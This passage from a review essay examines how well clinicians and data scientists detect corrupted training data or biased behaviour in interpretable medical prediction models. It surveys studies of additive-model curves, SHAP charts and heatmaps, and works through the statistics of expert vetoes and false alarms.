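More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can make a fault harder to see. The researchers tried two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other features. Both gave healthy patients oxygen ratios that were too low, but they spread these wrong values over a wide range instead of assigning a single value. The dip in predicted risk became a smooth curve that was too low for patients with poor lungs in general. An expert would have less reason to object to this curve, even though it affects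 more patients.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for editing such curves on screen, and doctors reviewed the curves. One physician on the team examined a model that used records of 26,564 patients to predict which children needed treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve extended down to 10°F (−12°C), which is not a possible body temperature. Predicted risk also peaked at about 96°F for no physiological reason, and it fell when blood pressure was very low, where a doctor would expect it to stay high.

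The physician thought the lowest blood-pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the team did not trace or remove them. It raised the predicted risk for all very low readings, reasoning that a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. The risk also jumped for very high readings that looked like errors, and the team left that jump in place for the same reason. It smoothed out the temperature peak without finding its cause.

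The team made similar changes to a pneumonia model in which the risk of death fell sharply after age 100. The model might have learned this from a handful of unusual patients, or people who live that long may really be tougher. The physicians had no good evidence either way, and chose to give the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. These changes were cautious and probably sensible for a model that doctors may use, but they left any errors in the records, where later models could learn them.

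The sepsis review also shows that an expert can prevent a needless correction. The risk was almost flat across a range of moderately fast breathing rates, and a straight rising line would have looked tidier. The physician objected that children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at those rates and rarely need treatment for sepsis, so the flat stretch contained useful information.

### Clinicians did no better than chance with charts of single patients

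The experts in these studies saw groups of patients or whole curves, but Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians one patient at a time in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. Their models used national records of 85,432 patients to predict whether men with prostate cancer would survive ten years after treatment.

The researchers first asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival. From the answers and further discussion with one clinician, they identified nine features that should only lower the chance of survival as they increased, including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a blood protein used to track the disease. An ordinary model broke these expectations. Its curve for tumour stage, for instance, went up and down. The researchers then trained an "aligned" model that had to follow the nine expected directions. Both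 models had an AUC of 0.77, so there was no reason to prefer either based on test score.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained pairs of models on only 400 patients each, so that the aligned and misaligned models in a pair would be about equally accurate but behave differently. Six clinicians watched a ten-minute video and took a short quiz on how to read the charts. Each clinician then compared the two models' SHAP charts for 36 patients. Each chart showed the five most important features for that patient, with the size and direction of their effects. The clinicians preferred the aligned model in 47.7% of the 216 comparisons (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance.

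Vallon and colleagues put more emphasis on a different result, that clinicians were more likely to choose the aligned model when the two charts differed more. Each extra unit on the researchers' measure of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.3 (p = 0.031). This suggests that clinicians can recognise a large departure from what they expect, but it doesn't change the overall result. They also weren't noticeably more confident when they chose the aligned model.

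The display probably explains much of the difficulty. If a model predicts better survival at stage 3 than at stage 2, the mistake is easy to see on a curve that covers both stages. A chart for one patient shows only the effect of that patient's own stage. The misaligned model's predictions may also have been reasonable for many of the patients. The experiment did not involve known data faults, so it doesn't measure how well clinicians detect them. But it suggests that people who can correctly say which way a feature should work may still fail to notice, from explanations of single predictions, that a model has the direction wrong.

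### Who found the cause?

The 15 clinicians in the first study did not diagnose either fault. They chose from five answers and had no reason to suspect the coma scores or the oxygen ratios. The researchers, some of whom worked in clinical departments, studied the disputed rules, guessed that intubation might explain them and extracted intubation data from MIMIC-III. Without that later release, they would have had no easy way to check their guess.

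They also had help from people who already knew about the faults. Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who later worked with Chen on the study of missing values, had told them that replacing missing oxygen ratios with the average could distort a model. The PhysioNet team had briefly mentioned how coma scores were coded when it explained how to calculate a different measure of illness, but most users of the data had overlooked this. The clinicians' answers were useful because they connected this scattered knowledge to specific rules in a particular model.

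Data faults may be easier to diagnose with tools that examine the records directly. Chen and colleagues trained additive models to predict which entries would be missing. They found, for example, that a patient with no bilirubin result was much more likely to have no sodium result. A clinician would expect this, because the larger set of routine blood tests that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. Such a pattern can help explain why a value is missing, though someone still has to know how the hospital orders its tests.

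### Nobody knows how many faults the experts missed

Gennatas and colleagues found two faults in MIMIC-II, but there is no list of all its faults, so we can't tell what share the method caught. The children's study produced no major finding, which is just as hard to interpret, because the data may have been clean or the clinicians may have missed something.

The clinicians also saw only the rules that the software had kept, and a rule could stand out only if the data differed from what they expected. A fault that strengthened a pattern they already believed in would not have stood out. Published examples may also make expert review look more effective than it is, since a team that discovers a striking fault has more to write about than one whose experts found nothing.

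To calculate a detection rate, researchers have to plant a known number of faults and count how many the reviewers find. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, with GPT-6 Astra as the reviewer. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but of the problems it reported that could be checked, 60% failed the check. Liu and Yang planted the flaws in the models' outputs rather than in the training data, and no clinician took part, so the result can't fill the gap in the clinical studies.

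## How often do people miss the fault when shown a model's reasons?

In tests with planted faults, showing people a faulty model's reasons has rarely been enough to make them reject it. But none of these tests covered an expert veto, in which people who know the subject review a model's named features before its release.

### Dog pictures with a planted tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to recognise ten breeds of dog. To make a faulty model, they added a spurious signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one breed. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to pictures of other breeds switched the prediction to that breed more than 85% of the time.

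They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of these people had trained a model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and said nothing to the others. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

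- a heatmap of the parts of the picture that mattered most
- concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on something a person has named, such as floppy ears
- the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
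| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had no warning gave the faulty models a 3 whichever explanation they saw, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these people did not clearly reject the models. Among people who had a warning, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected the models.

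The explanations were of some use, since people who saw only predictions gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 on a five-point scale. Even without a warning, people with heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty models one point below the sound ones. Among people with concept scores, those who were warned rated both kinds of model a point lower, so the gap was still one point. The warning may therefore have made people more suspicious of every model without making them better at telling faulty models from sound ones, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure.

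Heatmaps can also raise false alarms, because a sound model's heatmap can look much like a faulty one's. To measure this, the researchers added the tag to pictures and compared the heatmaps that sound and faulty models produced for them, using a similarity scale on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 for the dog models, depending on the type of heatmap, and from 0.45 to 0.69 for models that read X-rays of hands and knees.

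The researchers also scored each heatmap on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The faulty dog models scored 0.71 to 0.88, and the sound ones scored 0.73 to 0.81 even though they did not rely on the tag. Anyone who rejected models whose heatmaps highlighted the tag would reject sound models too. For the blurred background, the faulty dog models scored only 0.29 to 0.35, so the heatmaps largely failed to show the blur even though the models relied on it.

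### Software found signals that people couldn't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a simple test with drawings of shapes, heatmaps made of random noise scored 0.996 on the false-alarm measure, while ideal heatmaps scored 0.990. Because the measure can't separate the two, it is little help in judging how useful a heatmap is.

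They proposed a different test in which software replaces the human reviewer. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish faulty models from sound ones, using the explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60. When the explanations were heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on a set of flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on a set of three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

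On the three-dimensional shapes, the method did almost as well with pictures that lacked the planted signal and showed a shape not linked to it. People would see nothing odd in those heatmaps. This suggests that comparing explanations across many models can reveal a fault that people can't see in any single explanation.

But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal. A hospital that has bought one model has no such collection, and it could build one only if it already knew which signal to plant. A developer could still use the method to check for faults it already worries about.

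### Data scientists who explained the fault away

The test that comes closest to a veto on corrupted records used named features and an everyday subject. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), took US census data from 1994, altered some of the features, and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a model and its data, six with the curves of an additive model and five with SHAP charts. Four of the problems were in the features:

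| Problem in the data | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of high earners was replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employees were split among three names for the same category | 1 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

Together they noticed these problems in 11 of 44 opportunities. They did better on two broader questions. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight saw that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model.

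The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. The questions also pointed people to the right features, for example by asking how age was related to income. But with only 11 people, the rates are very uncertain. Four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%.

The altered ages made predicted income spike at 38, much as filled-in oxygen ratios caused a dip in the intensive care model. Nobody needs special training to find it odd that people of exactly 38 earn more than people of 37 or 39. Yet one participant noticed the spike, couldn't say what caused it, and decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the data and was reassured when the result agreed with the chart. The test could not have exposed the fault, because it used the same altered ages as the model.

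Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of them, they rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared to matter most. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model ready for deployment. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially with an additive model, but did not significantly lower their deployment ratings, so some people seem to have recommended the model despite having doubts.

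People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort. But across both tools, only 1.9% could accurately explain the score shown on a single feature's chart, and almost half didn't understand it at all. Clinicians would probably find such charts at least as hard to read. Clinicians in the intensive care study that uncovered the miscoded coma scores didn't have this difficulty, because they judged groups of patients and never had to interpret a model's scores.

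### Biased advice on patients who couldn't breathe

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

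Each clinician was assigned to diagnose two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to recognise age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, although pneumonia affects the lungs.

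| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little or not at all, and even 7.2 points would not have made up the whole loss.

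These clinicians knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, so they had the medical knowledge to object. But a heatmap has no labels, so to understand the fault, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bones, realise that bones reveal age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of disease. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

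A list of named features would have removed some of this guesswork, though it might not have exposed the bias. Age is sensible to consider when diagnosing pneumonia, so a doctor might well approve of it on a list. A curve showing the model's prediction jump at age 80 would have been much easier to question.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Seeing how a model works can even make its mistakes harder to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on New York apartment prices, with 3,800 members of the public. Everyone was shown the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated the prices, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom.

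One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone and greatly overestimated the price. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's calculation stayed closer to this overestimate than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who could see the calculation did worse than those who couldn't when there was no message, but the two groups did about equally well when there was one.

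In the third experiment, the disadvantage disappeared without any message. Participants had estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Other details of the procedure also changed, so the earlier estimates may not fully explain the result. Still, it would make sense for experts to write down what they expect before they see a model's curves. The clinicians in the intensive care study did something similar when they estimated each group's risk without knowing how many patients had died.

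The researchers had chosen the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights, where they could easily see that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see. The participants were trying to price an apartment rather than find a flaw in the whole model, and seeing the same weights made it harder for them to notice the mistake in that one price.

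### When the explanation itself is wrong

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave clinicians deliberately wrong explanations. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the features behind each dose. In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the system's dose, and finally with its dose and explanation. Three specialists had agreed on the reference doses.

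| Help from the system | Average error, in units of insulin | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

For another ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that features appeared with the wrong effects. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense by chance. The clinicians didn't know about the shuffling. On a score that combined accuracy with confidence, the system's benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, most of all for the four clinicians with one to three years' experience.

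The explanations therefore had some influence on the clinicians, and inexperienced staff may be more easily misled by bad ones. With eight people and ten cases, this is weak evidence. The score also doesn't measure how many clinicians realised an explanation was nonsense, because someone could notice and still choose a worse dose or feel less sure of a good one.

Earlier in the project, three specialists reviewed the system's explanations and objected to some. The researchers then constrained the explanation method to agree with medical knowledge, for instance by stopping it from giving too much weight to missing records. The share of listed items with a relevant feature and the right direction of effect rose from 63% to 80%, but the model that calculated the doses stayed the same. If that model relied on missing records, the new explanations would have hidden it, so this is the wrong way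 to respond to an expert's objection when looking for corrupted data.

Doctors in another experiment objected to a model's features unprompted. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. For some cases, the doctors saw doses recommended by an AI system, with or without a list of the features that had mattered most. The recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour without the list and by 85 with it, so the list did not increase the recommendation's influence.

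Afterwards, several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers had not planted a fault, so nobody knows whether these doctors had found one. Nagendran and colleagues discuss the comments mainly as an obstacle to persuading doctors to follow the system. In an audit, they would be a reason to check the training data.

This experiment also casts doubt on studies that only ask clinicians for their opinions. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations.

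*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Much of the evidence consists of opinions, and Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues describe this evidence as methodologically fragile. Explanations that highlight parts of an image often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or similar cases improved both opinions and decisions. This fits the result with dog pictures, where concept scores were the only explanation that led people to reject a faulty model.

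### Auditing a model is different from using it

Someone who audits a model decides whether it is fit to use at all. Someone who uses it on a case has a patient to treat or an apartment to price, and has to decide how much weight to give one prediction. An expert veto belongs to the audit, but most of the clinicians in these experiments were treating one case at a time:

| Study | Did participants know the subject? | Did they judge a whole model? | Did they see named features? | Where was the fault? |
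|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Only everyday knowledge | Yes | Only with concept scores | Training pictures |
| Kaur and colleagues | Only everyday knowledge | Yes | Yes | Training records |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | No | No | A model trained to be biased |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Only everyday knowledge | No | Yes | Prices for unusual apartments |
| He and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | The explanation |

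An auditor has some advantages over a clinician at the bedside, because the auditor can see a whole curve, has no prediction to follow for a particular patient, and has the job of finding faults. The drop of 11.3 points in the respiratory failure trial shows how much damage a biased model can do once clinicians use it, but it is weaker evidence about whether those clinicians would have approved the model if they had reviewed its features beforehand.

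The difficulty with unknown signals also applies only partly to feature lists. A heatmap can highlight a tag only in a picture that contains one, so a reviewer has to be looking at the right picture, whereas a feature list shows "patient ID" regardless of the patient. The reviewer only has to recognise that patient IDs don't belong in the model, even without having thought of them beforehand. But this advantage disappears when a fault involves ordinary features, as in the contest to find pneumonia cases, where the leak was in the number of conditions on a patient's record.

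The tendency to explain away a strange result is more worrying for the veto. The data scientists were judging a whole model, they could see the features' names, and the questions directed them to the altered ones, yet most didn't question the spike at 38. Lack of expertise can't be the reason, because the subject was familiar. Medical training might even make this worse, since a doctor can think of more mechanisms to explain an odd effect. But a doctor also has firmer expectations about what a curve should look like, which should help. These experiments can't show which matters more.

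The people who judged whole models also had to decide whether to release them, which is a different question from whether a feature is suspicious. Some of the people surveyed seem to have found a feature suspicious and still recommended a model with good test results. A veto needs a separate answer for each feature, and someone has to follow up the objections even if the reviewer likes the model overall.

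### What a direct test would look like

Researchers could test this directly with hospital records they have already checked carefully. They would make copies of the records, plant one fault in each of several copies, and leave the others unaltered. One copy might have missing values filled in with the average, another might include a feature that staff recorded only after the outcome, and another might have blood tests attached to the wrong patients. They would then train an additive model on each copy.

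Researchers could check whether the displays contain enough information to reveal the faults before recruiting anyone. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train software on the same information that participants would see and measure how often it gives the right answer. One of their tasks is to recognise models trained on faulty data, including data with missing values replaced by the average. If the software can't do better than guessing, clinicians probably can't either. People might still miss a fault that the software detects, because software can use patterns that people can't see.

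Clinicians from the relevant specialty would then review a mixture of models without knowing how many were faulty. They would accept or reject each feature's effect and give a reason. Rejecting an affected feature would count as a detection. The comparison would be the same feature in a model trained on an unaltered copy of the records, because even carefully checked records may contain undiscovered faults. If clinicians reject the age curve equally often with and without the planted fault, they haven't detected it.

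Data scientists without medical training should review the same models, to show how much medical knowledge helps. Half of the clinicians could write down the effects they expect before seeing any curves. The researchers could also compare feature lists, curves and charts of single patients, since the choice of display may matter as much as who reviews it.

The work required would be modest. About 100 independent judgements of a fault are enough to estimate its detection rate to within 10 percentage points. Several judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, so the researchers would need somewhat more. The clinicians in the intensive care study took about 20 seconds per rule, so each reviewer could probably judge a few dozen curves in an hour, even if curves take longer.

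A test of the veto should include some planted faults that exaggerate effects doctors already believe in. Reviewers will probably miss most of these, so leaving them out would make the veto look more reliable than it is.

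## What does a veto prove, and what should be done after one?

When a clinician rejects a feature in a real model, the rejection shows only that the display conflicts with what the clinician believes, because there is no list of planted faults to check it against. The data may be faulty, the display may misrepresent the model, the effect may be real but unknown to the clinician, or the pattern may be real in these data but not hold elsewhere.

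*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which several of these possibilities arose. The researchers studied models that classify medical images by training image-generating software to redraw each image with one visual attribute stronger or weaker. If a change altered a model's prediction, the model was sensitive to that attribute. A panel of machine learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then looked at the redrawn images and suggested explanations.

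One model used photographs of the outer eye to estimate how likely a patient was to have low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Thicker eyeliner raised the estimate. Any doctor would reject eyeliner as a sign of anaemia, but nothing suggests that the records were wrong. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the model's estimate of how likely the patient was to be female. The pattern was probably real, but it would fail in a clinic that asked patients to remove their make-up.

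Another model predicted high blood sugar from eye photographs. It gave lower estimates for patients with a thicker corneal arcus, a ring around the cornea that comes with age, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that sends its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older patients who stayed were unusually healthy. The model also associated pale eyelid edges with high blood sugar. This may be a real but previously undescribed sign of diabetes, since people with diabetes more often have disease in the oil glands of their eyelids.

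All of these explanations are hypotheses. For some other attributes, the experts could see what changed in the picture but couldn't describe it clearly or say why it might matter.

### The display can misrepresent the model

When features are correlated, the credit each feature gets for a prediction depends partly on the attribution method. Suppose a model uses only age, and predicts a 20% risk for old patients and 10% for young ones. Half the patients are old, so the average prediction is 15%. The dataset also records grey hair, which every old patient has and no young patient has.

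For an old patient, SHAP has 5 points of credit to divide between the features. Some versions of SHAP fill in unrevealed features with values that are typical given what is already known. In those versions, revealing grey hair first indicates that the patient is old, which raises the expected prediction by all 5 points. Averaging over both orders gives grey hair and age 2.5 points each. A doctor would then veto grey hair, even though the model ignores it. A version that draws the missing values from each feature's overall distribution would give grey hair no credit.

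Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, studied this with artificial data labelled by a rule they had written. When they made two features correlated and kept the rule the same, the SHAP values shrank. The values largely recovered when they were calculated against the original, uncorrelated data, so the shrinkage came from the comparison data, not from anything the model had learned. In another test, the researchers added redundant features that were mixtures of the original two. This changed the SHAP values substantially, and adding them back together did not restore the original values.

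The curves of an additive model describe that model exactly, but an equally accurate model may have different curves. For example, if a dataset contains the same blood test twice under two names, and each extra unit raises the log-odds of death by 2, a model can give the two copies weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. All three models make the same predictions, but an expert would probably veto the −3 because it makes a dangerous result look protective.

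*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) found large differences of this kind in real data. It used generalized additive models (GAMs) to predict who would reoffend in COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 defendants in Florida. Of three GAMs with similar accuracy, one showed no racial bias in the data and another showed a strong effect of race. The models also differed on whether a defendant's length of stay mattered. A model that relies on a few strong features can show no effect of race because it captures the same differences through correlated features, such as postcode.

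The choice of model can also hide a data fault. Chang and colleagues trained several additive models on the intensive care records in which missing oxygen ratios had been replaced with the average. Two of the three most accurate kinds showed the resulting dip in risk at that value. The third builds its curves from smooth pieces and couldn't bend sharply enough to show the dip, so it underestimated the risk over a wide range of ratios. A clinician who reviewed only that model would have seen much less to object to.

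An explanation can also be one-sided. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examined methods that explain one chosen answer at a time, including SHAP, LIME (another attribution method) and Grad-CAM (which makes heatmaps). These methods can give low scores to evidence against the chosen answer. Someone who sees only the top-scoring features may then overestimate how likely that answer is, because the choice of answer has leaked into the explanation.

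In one of their examples, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". The whole note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without "denies" the chance appears to be 80%. An expert reviewing this case might reject the model for relying on chest pain that the patient didn't have, even though the model had taken "denies" into account. The example assumes that the method was given the true outcome, but a similar problem can arise when it explains the model's own prediction. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, the highlighted passages may all be evidence that the patient will die, and a busy clinician could miss the evidence that the patient will survive.

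### Real signals that looked impossible

Radiologists widely believed that recognising a patient's race from a medical image was almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that standard image models could do it from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, and still did well on images from other hospitals. The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one.

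The researchers tested the obvious explanations but could not identify what the models were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. Models still did better than chance on images of 4 × 4 pixels, and one-ninth of an X-ray was usually about as informative as the whole.

Later work suggests that models predict race from chest X-rays at least partly by picking up on hospital practice. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the picture and kept only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. These counts predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.77. That score came from pooling several hospitals, so differences between them may have contributed. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found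 that the way staff take the X-ray also affects race prediction, and that correcting for this made models less likely to miss disease in underserved patients.

A model that could learn race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites evidence that models trained to diagnose a single disease contain about as much information on race as a model trained on everyday photographs. If so, the diagnostic models have learned little or no shortcut based on race.

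*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in AUC in one hospital's images. But the rate of false positives differed significantly by race in 107 of the models. The study attributes such differences to the use of one decision threshold for everyone. An expert who objected to them would be pointing to a real problem, but searching the records for errors would probably not solve it. (The tests could also have missed modest differences in AUC. In an analysis that separated patients by hospital, a typical difference had to reach about 0.07 to count as significant.)

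Sex is another characteristic that clinicians aren't trained to read from a photograph of the retina. AI can identify it with an AUC of 0.97, according to Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. Their earlier studies found that women tend to have a more oval optic disc, blood vessels closer to the centre of vision, and a greener colour around the disc. A simpler model that used 42 such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.80, so much of what the AI uses is still unexplained.

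The strength of this signal also depends on whose eyes were photographed. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on photographs of volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large health study. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 from a mixed group of clinic patients.

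An expert's disbelief is sometimes justified, but not always. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models appeared to tell from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer. A surgeon who doubted this would have been right, because such models often rely on differences in X-ray equipment or markers that identify the clinic. The same surgeon might have doubted that knee X-rays can predict how much pain a patient feels, but they can, and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes that link as previously unknown.

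### A disagreement that nobody resolved

*Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model* (Chi, Moghadas-Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2023) used Taiwanese insurance records of 168,693 patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital, with a model that predicted death within 30 days. Eight physicians rated the risk of death for 402 of these patients from their records, without knowing who had died or how well the model performed.

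The researchers ranked each diagnosis by how much more often it appeared in high-risk records than in low-risk ones, once using the model's SHAP scores and once using the physicians' ratings. The top five diagnoses were the same both times: respiratory failure, sepsis, pneumonia, shock and acute kidney injury. Urinary tract infection ranked 6th for the model and 365th for the physicians.

Chi and colleagues assume that other illnesses misled the model. Of the patients with a urinary infection, 23% also had pneumonia, 19% had respiratory failure and 12% had sepsis. Their explanation is plausible, but the physicians saw the same combinations of diagnoses and did not rank urinary infection highly.

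Other explanations are also possible. SHAP may have assigned importance to urinary infection that belonged to sepsis. Urinary infections may be more dangerous in these frail patients than physicians think. The records were kept for insurance payments and contain no laboratory results, so the diagnosis codes may reflect billing habits, which could differ in another country. When the researchers also took earlier visits into account, urinary infection dropped out of the model's top ten, so the ranking depends on how they calculated it. A useful next step would be to compare death rates in patients who had a urinary infection but none of the more serious diagnoses.

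### Most vetoes may be false alarms

Even a good reviewer will produce many false alarms if corrupted features are rare. Suppose a model has 100 features, of which 2 are corrupted, and the reviewer vetoes half of the corrupted features and 5% of the sound ones. On average, that gives 1 correct veto and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false alarms.

share of vetoes that are right = correct vetoes / all vetoes = 1 / 5.9 ≈ 17%

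If the two detections are independent, the expert misses both corrupted features with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of catching at least one is 75%. If one bug corrupted both features, and an expert who misses one always misses the other, the chance is 50%.

Nobody has measured these rates for experts reviewing named features, so it is worth seeing how much the result depends on them:

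| Corrupted features out of 100 | Corrupted features rejected | Sound features rejected | Average correct vetoes | Average false alarms | Vetoes that are right | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 17% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% | 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 0.5 | 4.9 | 9% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 51% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 53% | 99.9% |

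Making the expert much better at spotting corrupted features raises the share of correct vetoes only from 17% to 27%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of sound features instead triples that share. But an easy way for an expert to cut false alarms is to veto fewer features, which would probably mean missing more corrupted ones.

A veto is also weak evidence that a large model has any fault. If a model has 100 features and all of them are sound, the chance that the expert rejects at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With 10 features it is 40%. A rule that treated any veto as proof of bad data would therefore flag almost every large model.

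### Investigate before deleting

In the first example, a team that deleted every rejected feature would lose about five sound features for each corrupted one it removed, and on average it would leave the other corrupted feature in place. It would also lose a clue that the same problem may affect other features. In the cancer-detection contest, deleting the patient ID would have left the image features that revealed the same information.

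Deleting a sound feature can worsen a model's predictions, sometimes mainly for small groups. Chang and colleagues measured this with a loss score, which rises when a model gives a low probability to what happened. Removing race from the COMPAS model raised the loss by 0.1% overall, but by 6% for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so that figure is unreliable. In a much larger set of census records, removing sex from a model of income raised the loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. These features weren't corrupted, and there may be legal or ethical reasons to leave them out, but the results show how much a mistaken veto could worsen predictions.

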